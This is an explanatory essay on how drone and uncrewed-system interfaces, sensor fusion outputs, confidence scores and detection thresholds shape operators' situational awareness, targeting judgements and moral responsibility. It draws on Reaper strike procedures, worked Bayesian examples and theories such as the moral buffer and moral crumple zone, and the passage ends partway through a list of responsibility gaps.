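# Interface design for uncrewed systems and the ethical judgement of their operators

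## The operator, the screen and the decision

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard. A person elsewhere, the operator, directs or supervises it through an interface, which consists of displays, controls, alerts and prompts. Air forces use such systems to watch people and sometimes to kill them, emergency services use drones to look for survivors, and shipping companies expect to run vessels from control rooms on shore. In all three settings, lives can depend on an operator who has little information beyond what the interface shows. The interface's design therefore affects how well operators understand and judge a situation, and who is accountable for the result.

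Pilots on board an aircraft also depend on displays, but they have other senses to fall back on. Hobbs points out in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that a remote pilot cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and the camera may give only a narrow "soda straw" view. One pilot he quotes had commanded an aircraft to level off and did not know that the throttle had stuck. Unable to feel the aircraft's motion, the pilot noticed only when the digital gauge read 300 feet above the commanded altitude.

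Software increasingly processes the picture as well. It may perform sensor fusion, combining data from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is there. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of rescue drones, describes what operators see as "already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". The head of one company that sells such software to drone and naval aircraft crews said "We sit between the crew member and the sensor" in an interview for *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026).

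### Inside a control station

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, is a good example because its crews and its maker have publicly described its control station. The basic crew is a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. *MQ-9 Reapers fly training missions at Creech AFB* (Glynn, 2026) lists the same two roles as older accounts.

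Kowalski (2017), an Air Force captain who had trained drone crews and then flown the Reaper, described the station from the pilot's seat in *The Future of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in Special Operations*. The pilot had a head-up display for flying and a map, the "tracker", that showed the aircraft's position over digital terrain. Crews typed points of interest into the map, so a typing error could put a point in the wrong place. A weapons panel let the pilot change the settings of each missile or bomb. Text chat carried airspace notices, orders to move and traffic warnings, while a single radio carried voice. The radio could scan five channels, but it stayed on an active one until the transmission ended, so the crew missed anything on the other four during that time.

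Kowalski complained that all this arrived at once. Chat often held more messages about airspace than about the target, and a pilot talking to troops on the ground could easily miss a message as it scrolled past. He illustrated the problem with an invented mission in which a crew spots enemy sentries during a check-in with air traffic control but cannot switch over in time to warn its own ground team, and the sentries open fire. He designed the story to support his case for a second radio, but the equipment did have the bottleneck he described.

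Pond, Webster and colleagues (2012), in *Allocation of Communications to Reduce Mental Workload*, roughly quantified the same problem by simulating a pilot's workload over a demanding ten-hour mission segment and varying the mix of voice and text communication. With no voice, the simulated pilot spent 33.1 percent of the time above a threshold set near the limit of what a person can handle without performing worse. With 40 percent voice, that fell to 24.5 percent. Reading and typing compete with watching the aircraft, but past a certain point voices compete with each other. No real pilots took part, and the inputs came from expert judgement, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

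Newer stations have a tidier layout. Older Reaper stations had four screens, according to AIN's *General Atomics Rolls Out Improved Ground Station for Reaper* (2017). The replacement has two rows of screens. The upper row shows a wide computer-generated view of the terrain, with nose-camera video and instrument readings laid over the middle screen. The lower row has a panel for checklists, communications and sensor status, a touchscreen map, and a spare screen that users can configure. General Atomics' page for a later model, *Certifiable Ground Control Station (CGCS)*, lists five touchscreens, electronic checklists, and a throttle and stick inspired by those of fighter jets, for anything from manual flying to fully automated operation.

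Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist and a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), criticised the old layout. She said that the stations "were designed by engineers for engineers" and left operators to hunt for information, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul* reported. She considered this one of the reasons why remotely piloted aircraft had six times the accident rate of crewed ones. Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, thought that designers could have prevented some of the faults by applying existing cockpit rules. But accident rates are a poor measure of screen design, because Hobbs also blames uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

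### One strike, from detection to approval

Thompson's *Cleared hot* and Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission*, both written for Air Force public affairs, describe how a Reaper crew comes to fire a missile. They give the procedure as the service intends it to run. Some targets are vetted long before the flight, but Thompson reports that most of the wing's strikes were against targets that came up while the aircraft was already overhead.

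Such a strike starts with the video. The sensor operator steers the camera while the pilot flies. An intelligence coordinator in the same station tells them about threats, weather and terrain. At another site, imagery analysts watch the live feed, and Clausen writes that on zoomed-in images they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun.

When the crew thinks it has a valid target, the pilot calls a joint terminal attack controller, the person on the ground who directs aircraft in an attack. The controller takes the matter to the ground force commander. Kowalski notes that units on the ground can receive the drone's video at a forward base. The commander also weighs a targeting specialist's estimate of the damage to civilians and their property, and a military lawyer's advice. If the commander accepts the case, he seeks approval from the first one-star general above him.

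Approval then passes back down to the crew. The controller gives the pilot a "9-line", a standard attack briefing, and the pilot briefs the sensor operator. The crew runs its checklists. The pilot pulls the trigger, and the sensor operator holds the laser crosshairs on the target until the missile arrives. The whole process can take a few minutes or several hours.

Before the missile is released, the controller can call an abort and the crew holds fire. After release, the controller can still order an abort, and the sensor operator steers the missile to an empty area by moving the laser spot there. In Thompson's account of a launch, the countdown starts at ten seconds, so within about that time someone has to have a doubt and tell the right person, and an operator has to act on it by hand.

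By then at least seven people have had a part in the decision, and most of them have worked from something other than the sensor operator's screen. A blurred shape that the sensor operator was unsure about can be reported to the general as a "valid target", and the general won't learn of the doubt unless somebody says it or types it.

### Manual control, in the loop and on the loop

Under manual control the operator steers continuously, which is difficult at a distance. Hobbs puts the delay between a command and its visible effect at a second or more when the signal goes by satellite, and an aircraft that needed constant steering would be in danger whenever the link dropped. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have some automation, and the pilot mostly supervises. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament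 research institute, that studies of reconnaissance drones found many operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the aircraft to itself.

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. These terms fit functions better than whole machines. A drone may follow its route on its own while a pilot watches, ready to override it, but fire its weapons only when someone pulls the trigger. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, called this mixture shared control and gave armed drones as an example. At the time, sentry guns on some borders also had a human in the loop: they identified human targets by themselves but needed a person's authorisation to fire. Air defence systems in their autonomous modes had a human on the loop, and some of them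 had shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

According to the ICRC, on-the-loop supervision requires an operator who knows at every moment what is going on, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, such as a reliable link or a physical switch. Merchant shipping shows how an operator can lose that awareness even without an enemy or time pressure. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, defines four degrees of ship autonomy, and in the third degree people elsewhere control a ship with no crew aboard. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *What factors may influence decision-making*, reviewed research on people who work with autonomous machines to find lessons for the designers of such ships. They warn that on a long, uneventful passage the person watching gets bored and then needs time to catch up when something happens.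 A drone operator in the same state has less time to recover, because ships move slowly.

An operator can be in the loop without exercising much judgement, for example by approving every recommendation after a two-second glance. Lawyers and ethicists therefore speak of "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to people who understand it.

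### What the operator has to know

Situational awareness is the usual name for the operator's grasp of events. In 1995 Endsley, the critic of the Reaper stations, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means for the task, and foreseeing what comes next. Puscas treats her version as standard.

One of Hobbs's cases shows the difference. Drones carry a stored plan that they fly on their own if the radio link fails. In this case the plan was sound at take-off, but the crew did not update it as the aircraft moved. At the first level, an operator sees where the aircraft is and which plan is loaded. At the second, the operator realises that the plan no longer suits the aircraft's location. At the third, the operator sees that if the link failed now, the aircraft would fly into the ground on its way to the next waypoint. The link held, and the crew that took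 over found the error. Until then the aircraft had been flying normally, so nothing on the gauges looked wrong.

Operators also need to know how far to trust the software's advice. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice worth following. A display that makes operators reject the software's advice more often therefore improves their judgement only if they reject it when it is wrong.

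### What a sound decision requires

In war the law sets the minimum, and three rules matter most:

- **Distinction:** attackers must aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** an attack on a lawful target is still forbidden if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
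- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target proves to be wrong or the harm excessive.

Distinction depends on what the operator can recognise from the image and any label attached to it. To judge proportionality, the operator needs to know who else is nearby, including people outside the camera's narrow view. The operator also needs to predict who will be there when the missile lands, which is Endsley's third level of situation awareness. How much civilian harm is too much is a value judgement that no display can supply. Precautions require time and a working abort control. An operator who checked nothing properly has broken the rule on precautions, even if the missile happens to hit a fighter and harms no civilian. A sound decision needs reasons that the operator had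 at the time and could give afterwards.

Civil work has no enemy, so its demands are different. Rescuers who cannot reach everyone have to practise triage, and fairness requires them to choose whom to help first by need and by the chance of doing good. Longo sees a danger that people whose needs are hard to measure will be left out if being visible to the system comes to mean being eligible for rescue. A drone may not detect a survivor under a collapsed roof, for example. Safety covers rescuers, bystanders and other aircraft. Privacy matters because a drone that looks for survivors also films people who never agreed to it, and Longo warns that data and categories drift between civil and military uses unless designers deliberately build in limits.

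The word "responsibility" covers both accountability and felt responsibility. Accountability means being required to explain a decision to others and to bear the consequences. Felt responsibility is how far a person experiences an outcome as their own doing, whoever is formally accountable. A person can have much of one and little of the other. A sensor operator who guided a missile may feel that he killed someone, although a general approved the strike and a lawyer cleared it. A supervisor who signed for a system's actions may be fully accountable and feel almost nothing. Rules, inquiries and disciplinary records show who had to answer for a decision, but evidence of felt responsibility has to come from self-reports or indirect laboratory measures, and a finding about one kind of responsibility does not automatically apply to the other.

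The same caution applies to the wider evidence. Theory and worked calculation show what should follow from a design if the assumptions hold. Experiments can show that a change on the screen causes a change in behaviour, but they usually involve volunteers and simulated targets, with nobody at risk. Investigators of crashes and mistaken strikes deal with real deaths and can sometimes reconstruct what the crew saw minute by minute, but they rarely study the days when the same screen worked well. Evidence about ordinary practice comes from reports on systems in use and operators' own accounts, all influenced by secrecy, memory and self-interest. Rules and design methods record what governments and engineers believe a good interface must do, but only experiments and evidence from use can establish whether such an interface improves anyone's judgement.

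## What software does to sensor data before the operator sees them

A drone's cameras and radar produce pixels, heat readings and echoes, but the operator may see a box around a figure, a label such as "armed", a percentage, and the figure's place in a list of people to check first. A fusion output is any such result that sensor fusion passes to the operator. The software produces it through a series of estimates, each of which can be wrong, and the operator often sees only the last one.

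### From pixels to a ranked list

Suppose a drone watches a village with a daylight camera and a heat-sensing camera, while a radar on another aircraft covers the same ground. In the first step, detection, the software searches the data for patterns that could be a person or a vehicle and discards the rest. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), object detectors do not calculate a probability that a region is unoccupied. If the detector draws no boxes in a courtyard, the courtyard may be empty, or the detector may have missed the people there.

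The software then works out which reports concern the same object, a step called association. The heat camera picks up a warm body at a gate, and two seconds later the radar picks up something moving four metres away. If the software decides that both are the same person, it adds both reports to one track, a running record of an object's position and movement. A wrong match adds evidence about one person to another person's track. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how Airbus built NATO's standard identification method into command systems for ships and ground forces. Bodenmüller writes that with many sensors, this stage ends in a "hard decision" on whether to use a report, although the method can give less weight to reports whose match was doubtful.

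Classification then gives the object a type or an identity. In the NATO method, the software looks up how likely each source's report would be if the object were friendly, hostile or neutral. It multiplies these likelihoods across sources, checks them for contradictions, and combines them with an estimate of how common each kind of object is in the area.

After that, the software may assess the situation, meaning how objects relate to each other, such as whether three trucks on a road are a convoy. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, use this example to show how much the assessment depends on definitions. The trucks qualify if a convoy is any cluster of vehicles, but they may not if it needs a suitable lead vehicle. Finally, the software estimates what each object might do or what might happen to it, and ranks the objects by danger or urgency.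 An operator with little time will start at the top of the list and may not reach the bottom.

### The JDL levels and the place of the user

Engineers usually describe this work with the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US Defense Department committee whose data fusion group devised it in the late 1980s. In its later form it has these levels:

- **Level 0:** signals and features, such as a radar pulse or an edge in an image.
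- **Level 1:** individual objects, with their position, movement and identity.
- **Level 2:** situations, meaning the relations between objects.
- **Level 3:** impacts, meaning what may happen and with what consequences.
- **Level 4:** the fusion system itself, including how well it is performing and, in early versions, how to adjust it.

In the village, detection runs from Level 0 into Level 1, where the software also matches reports to people and classifies them. It looks for convoys at Level 2 and ranks dangers at Level 3. The levels need not run in numerical order. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), several of whose authors had worked on the model for decades, warns against treating it as scripture ("We made it up"). It stresses that data can flow between any of the levels, and that machine learning may infer a situation directly from raw measurements.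 In that case an operator who doubts the conclusion has no intermediate label to inspect.

None of these levels describes the operator's part, so in 2003 Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed a Level 5, "user refinement", to cover how people interact with and control the fusion process. An operator might send a camera back for another look, or revise his own idea of what the picture means. Llinas and colleagues left Level 5 out of their 2004 revision because it was not yet in common use. *DFIG level 5 (user refinement) issues supporting situational assessment reasoning* (Blasch, 2005) described two diverging camps, one pressing for more automation and the other for the role of the user.

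The proposal has since become more widely accepted, but its meaning is not settled. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls the JDL model the de facto standard and lists user refinement as an ordinary part of it. Steinberg and colleagues, including Blasch, group user refinement with the management of sensors and other resources, and add that people can perform any of the fusion functions. *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, so a product that offers "Level 2 fusion" may assess situations or merely combine image features.

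The dispute affects what an interface must include. If the operator only receives the fusion output, the screen needs to show little else. An operator who takes part in fusion needs a way to question a track, exclude a distrusted source or ask for new data. Bodenmüller describes such a control on warships. Merchant vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio, and these broadcasts are easy to fake, so his system compares them with other information and alerts the operator to large discrepancies. The operator can then exclude the broadcast from the calculation or declare the vessel a spoofing target, and either choice can change the identity the software proposes.

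### Two sensors and one armed person in twenty

Calculating the probability that a flagged person is armed shows what sensor fusion adds and how it can go wrong. Suppose one person in twenty in an area is armed, and each of two sensors flags 90 percent of the armed people it observes and 10 percent of the unarmed.

Among 2,000 people, 100 are armed and 1,900 are not. A sensor flags 90 of the armed people and 190 of the unarmed, so only 32 percent of the people it flags are armed. Unarmed people are so numerous that even a 10 percent error rate among them produces more flags than the armed people do, which makes the share much lower than the roughly 90 percent many people would expect.

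Now suppose both sensors observe everyone and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Of the 100 armed people, 81 are flagged by both sensors, as are 19 of the 1,900 unarmed people. A person flagged by both therefore has an 81 percent chance of being armed.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results in fewer steps. The starting odds that a person is armed are 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely for an armed person as for an unarmed one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by nine. One flag makes them 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent, and two make them 81 to 19, or 81 percent.

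But suppose the two "sensors" are two programs analysing the same camera feed, and the second always repeats the first. If the first mistakes a walking stick for a rifle, so does the second. The same 280 people now have two flags each, and 90 of them are armed, so the probability that a flagged person is armed is still 32 percent. Software that multiplies the odds by nine for each flag will report 81 percent.

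Llinas and colleagues call this error double counting, or "rumor-propagation". It arises easily in a network, where one crew's report can go to a headquarters, come back to a neighbouring crew under the headquarters' name, and enter that crew's system as new evidence. Their remedy is to attach a "pedigree" to each message, information that lets the receiving system process it correctly. Bodenmüller points out that military data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identification, so the receiver cannot see the evidence behind it. He prefers to send the underlying likelihoods. NATO's standard for the method, *STANAG 4162* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on fusing sources that depend on one another, but software can correct for a shared source only if it has information that the source is shared.

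Sensors can also be partly dependent, as when two different cameras on one aircraft look through the same haze from the same angle. If the second sensor copies the first half of the time and judges independently the other half, the chance that two matching flags are correct is 45 percent. Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, calculated the effect of adding sensors to aircraft identification at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. Four imperfect sensors that recognised half of the hostile aircraft also labelled about 1 percent of friendly ones hostile. With three more imperfect sensors, that fell to about 0.2 percent. He invented the sensor figures for illustration and assumed that all seven sensors were independent.

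### What a red icon leaves out

Suppose the interface draws a red icon over anyone whose calculated probability of being armed exceeds 50 percent. The software assumes that one person in twenty is armed and treats all reports as independent and current. The table compares what the operator sees with the correct probability in several cases. A "contrary report" means a sensor observed the person and raised no flag.

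| Evidence behind the display | Correct probability | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent flags | 81% | Red icon |
| Two flags from the same camera feed | 32% | Red icon |
| Two independent flags where one person in a hundred is armed | 45% | Red icon |
| Two independent flags, with an even chance that the track has since switched to someone else | 43% | Red icon |
| Three independent flags and one contrary report | 81% | Red icon |
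| One flag and one independent contrary report | 5% | No icon |
| Two independent contrary reports | 0.065% | No icon |

The icon does not show the base rate, the share of people in the area who are armed. An estimate made during fighting may be far too high once the fighters have left and families have come back. The sensors work as well as before, but a person with two flags is now more likely to be unarmed than armed.

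The combined figure also hides conflicts between sensor reports. Three flags and one contrary report give the same figure as two unopposed flags, because the contrary report cancels exactly one flag. An operator might still want to know about the contrary report, especially if it came from the sensor with the best view. A person whom one sensor reports as armed and another as unarmed looks the same to the operator as a person whom both report as unarmed, although the first is about 77 times as likely to have a weapon.

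Old data cause a different error. If the flagged person has walked through a crowd, the tracker may have followed someone else out of it. If the chance of such a switch is even, the right figure is 43 percent, halfway between 81 percent and the 5 percent that applies to a stranger. Even if the tracker followed the right person, that person may have put the weapon down. A red icon looks the same one second and ten minutes after the last observation unless the designer makes it fade or adds a timestamp.

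Being classified as "armed" does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because guards, police officers and farmers may carry guns. If the legend defines red as "threat", the designer has turned a Level 1 classification into a Level 3 conclusion without further evidence.

### When a score is not a probability

In the example so far, the sensors' error rates were known. In practice an operator may see a score from a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort images into categories. A score of 0.8 can be read as 80 percent only if the classifier is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which examines how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, gives the usual definition: a detector is calibrated if its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. To test this, developers group predictions by score and count how many in each group were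 right. Calibration alone does not make a system useful, because software that gave everyone in the example a score of 5 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify anyone.

A classifier's scores can lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 without matching how often it is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a program that classified images by whether they contained a vehicle. Its scores were closer to 0 and 1 than its accuracy justified, so the researchers had to move them towards the middle. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of models that find plants from a written description, the same object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. With a threshold of 0.5, the object would appear on the screen under the first wording but not the second.

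The base rate matters here as well. Suppose a developer tests one of the two sensors on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people. Nine out of ten flags are correct, so the developer sets the display to show "90%" beside each flag. In an area where one person in twenty is armed, only 32 percent of flags would be correct even if the sensor performed as well as it did in the test, but the display would still show "90%".

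Developers can correct a detector's confidence scores after training, but the correction may fail when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that modern detectors tend to be overconfident and that corrections fitted to familiar data fail on unfamiliar data. Correcting the scores also does not restore lost information. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Most of this evidence comes from driving and farming, so it shows how calibration fails but not how large the error is in a military system. Bodenmüller published no performance results for his system because they would have disclosed restricted information.

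Predictions about people's intentions are even harder to calibrate. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) notes that a person can check the label "tank" against the sensor data but cannot check a prediction of an enemy's intentions in advance. The prediction may remain in dispute afterwards, so he considers calibration and similar measures of reliability least helpful for these predictions. On a screen, however, "70%" looks equally reliable beside "tank" and beside "preparing to attack".

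### Where to set the threshold

The software marks a person on the screen when the probability that they are armed exceeds a threshold, and any threshold trades missing armed people against wrongly marking unarmed ones. In the example with two independent sensors, a threshold of 50 percent marks everyone with two flags. That catches 81 armed people, misses 19, and wrongly marks 19 who are unarmed. A threshold of 4 percent marks everyone with at least one flag, which misses only one armed person but wrongly marks 361 unarmed people. A threshold above 81 percent marks nobody.

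Choosing between these settings requires judging how bad each error is. If wrongly marking an unarmed person is *C* times as bad as missing an armed one, marking someone does less expected harm than not marking them when the odds that they are armed exceed *C* to 1. A threshold of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, while a threshold of 90 percent treats a wrongful mark as nine times as bad as a miss. For rescuers, if missing a survivor is fifty times as bad as searching an empty house, the threshold should be about 2 percent.

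The harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator uses the software's marks. If a red icon only prompts the operator to point a camera at someone, a false alarm wastes a minute and invades that person's privacy, but if the icon supports a strike, a false alarm can kill a civilian. A detection threshold that a designer chose for directing attention is far too low for deciding whom to attack, yet the icon will look the same in both uses.

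Ralston worked out how to label aircraft using five labels from "friend" to "hostile", of which only "hostile" would generally lead to an attack. He gave each possible error a penalty, with the largest for firing on a friend, and looked for the labelling rule with the lowest expected penalty. He compared three cases with identical sensors. When 90 percent of aircraft were friendly, the best rule labelled 13 percent of hostile aircraft and 0.06 percent of friendly ones "hostile". It labelled most of the hostile aircraft "unknown-assume enemy". When 99 percent were friendly, no combination of sensor readings justified the label "hostile". Many more combinations justified it when he assumed equal numbers of friends and enemies and made the penalty for calling an enemy a friend the same as for the reverse.

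Ralston assigned these judgements about losses to "command authorities", who would weigh the military and political consequences. His example counts neutral aircraft as friends, so it cannot treat hitting an airliner as worse than hitting an allied fighter. The NATO method that Bodenmüller describes can, because its table of losses separates civilian from military objects on each side. It also allows different tables for different circumstances, so when the alert state changes from peace to tension, the software can propose a different label for the same aircraft on the same sensor evidence. An operator who sees the label change needs to know whether the aircraft did something new or someone changed the table.

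Engineers, rather than commanders, often set a detector's threshold before delivery by maximising a statistical score on test data. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* used F1, a common measure that gives equal weight to finding every object and to avoiding false alarms. F1 is a reasonable default for plants, but it ignores the consequences of a mistake. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also points out that a threshold tuned once on familiar data does not guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions. The need to involve users is not a new idea. Krüger and Ziegler (2008), in *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration*, proposed a way of setting up NATO's method around them.

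Ralston defends writing down the value of a civilian's life instead of leaving the matter to an experienced officer. He argues that officers' rules already contain such judgements, along with assumptions about how common enemies are, and that stating them lets others examine and change them. This is a good argument for explicit thresholds, but it does not make the numbers reliable. He concedes that nobody is likely to measure sensor performance in every relevant condition and suggests that a panel of experts could supply estimates for now. A threshold that looks precise may therefore rest on a guess about the sensors as well as a value judgement about the errors.

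Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario by a group that investigates civilian harm in war, illustrates how a threshold can discourage an analyst from questioning a classification. Software gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, the minimum for classifying him as a member of the opposing army. The analyst can reject the classification but has only three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated posts and phone contacts. He skips part of it and confirms the classification. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, which would have to come from accounts of real targeting systems.

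### Ways to show the result

Designers can pass on more than a coloured icon. The main options keep different parts of the evidence:

| Display | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The category, readable at a glance | How close the case was to the threshold, and why |
| Single number, such as "81%" | The strength of the combined evidence | Shared sources, disagreement and age |
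| Range, such as "32–81%" | Doubt about the calculation, here about whether two flags are independent | The reason for the doubt |
| List of sources with times | Common origins and old reports | A combined estimate, which the operator has to form |
| Conflict warning | The fact that reports disagree | Which report is right |

None of these options shows the base rate unless the designer adds it, for instance with the line "assumes 1 in 20 armed". Designers can also combine the options, so that a colour may draw the operator's attention to a person and a click may open the sources.

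*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes a display for pilots that separates belief, disbelief and ignorance. An ordinary figure of 50 percent can mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence, and a pilot would respond differently to each. In one example, the overall result is "enemy", but the display also shows that part of the sensor evidence supports "neutral". The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information.

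*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar screen in a scenario where an officer guards a military camp using an airborne camera. The screen shows the software's confidence and the features that contributed most to its assessment. For one group of moving people, "playing" and "running" have similar scores, and "digging" scores lower but is still plausible. Showing only the highest-scoring label could have hidden this uncertainty. The officer can respond to it by postponing a decision until more information arrives. The officer and the software eventually identify the group as children at play.

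Longo, writing about rescue drones, also advises designers to show conflicting data and the limits of a model's confidence instead of combining them into one score or colour. He treats icons, map scales and alert thresholds as moral choices because they affect what operators notice and consider. The calculations above partly support him, because they show that a display that omits the source, age or base rate can make a 32 percent case look the same as an 81 percent one. Experiments with people would be needed to show whether operators would read a fuller display correctly and in time.

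Time also limits how much of the fusion process an operator can check. Couch and Miller argue that a person cannot be in the loop for a decision while AI speeds it up. Their design therefore keeps the pilot in the loop for the final identification but only on the loop for the sensors, the fusion and the recommendation.

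## Theories of how an interface changes responsibility

A red icon that hides the age and source of a report can lead an operator to the wrong decision. It may also affect how responsible the operator feels for that decision and whom others blame for it. Theories of these effects come mostly from engineers, philosophers and social scientists who reason from cases. These theories explain how an interface could shift responsibility, but they cannot show how often it does.

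### The moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued that the interface of a system able to harm people can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users separate themselves from their actions. Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing about decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action that a person may accept or reject. She argued from three premises: distance weakens restraint, people treat opaque automation as an agent, and they treat its advice as authoritative.

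On distance, she relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported that soldiers sometimes refused to kill at close quarters but almost never refused to fire from far away. Grossman counts a screen or thermal sight as a separate source of distance. The operator knows that a missile will cause suffering but sees and hears little that would make the suffering feel real.

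Automation seems like an agent when it acts without asking and gives little feedback. Airline pilots have asked about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and she suspects the computer becomes one more member of the group. She therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. A Reaper strike doesn't follow this suggestion, since it involves seven or more people, although each of them may also catch an error.

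Her example of advice that turns into authority is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to consult it, but if its predictions keep proving right, overworked staff may start to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves that the computer ended the patient's life support. She presents this as a danger and does not report that it happened.

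Small details can add to the buffer. In one military tool for planning strikes, the help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought that such a graphic could increase planners' detachment by making lethal work look like a game. She considered the objection that a friendly picture helps people who are already under stress, but argued that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to relieve it. She did not compare planners working with and without the dog.

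The premise about distance is the hardest to apply to drones. A soldier with a bayonet and a bomber crew differ in their distance from the target, but also in the danger they face and what they can see. A drone operator may be thousands of miles away and still watch one person closely. Longo argues that physical distance does not reliably create moral distance, and points to operators who suffer moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame over harm they took part in or could not prevent. What the screen shows may therefore matter more than physical distance. A red icon shows the operator much less of the person than a video feed does, even when the target is equally far away.

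Cummings also expects people who feel less responsible to become less accountable. That does not follow, because an inquiry can hold operators accountable even if they felt little responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

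One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

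Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then made matters worse. It stopped at very steep angles because the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and it came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

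Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. The same reasoning could apply to a weapon with a human on the loop. If the specification requires a veto button and a few seconds to press it, the weapon complies even if hardly anyone could use the button well.

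Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the harm became known slowly, after investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of a malfunction. The comparison suggests that an operator who gets a confusing warning is more likely to be blamed than one who gets no warning.

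She chose these cases to illustrate a concept, and she studies public blame, mainly in the United States, more than legal liability. She also accepts that the operators made mistakes. To call the blame misplaced, one has to judge how much control they had.

### Feeling less responsible and taking more blame

Because the moral buffer concerns felt responsibility and the moral crumple zone concerns accountability, one interface can produce both. An operator who sees the label "armed" and presses "approve" may feel that the software chose the target, but the log records the operator's name and the time. Longo describes this problem in drone triage, where a log may show that an operator approved a casualty's category but not how uncertain the category was. Investigators who read such a log will find one human decision, even though the operator may not have felt that the decision was theirs.

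*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, supports the half of this theory that concerns feelings. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with one.

An interface change that makes operators feel more responsible can also make them easier to blame. For example, a prompt that makes the operator confirm "I accept responsibility for this decision" might weaken the moral buffer. But if the prompt adds no new information or options, it mainly creates better evidence against the operator.

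### Four responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap", because nobody could predict or control them well enough to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide this into four problems. Each could arise after a strike on someone whom software had wrongly labelled as armed:

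- **Culpability gap:** nobody deserves blame, although someone did wrong or the harm was avoidable. The operator reasonably trusted the label, the engineer trusted the test data, and the commander trusted the engineer.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot explain their reasons to each other. The operator can say only that the icon was red.
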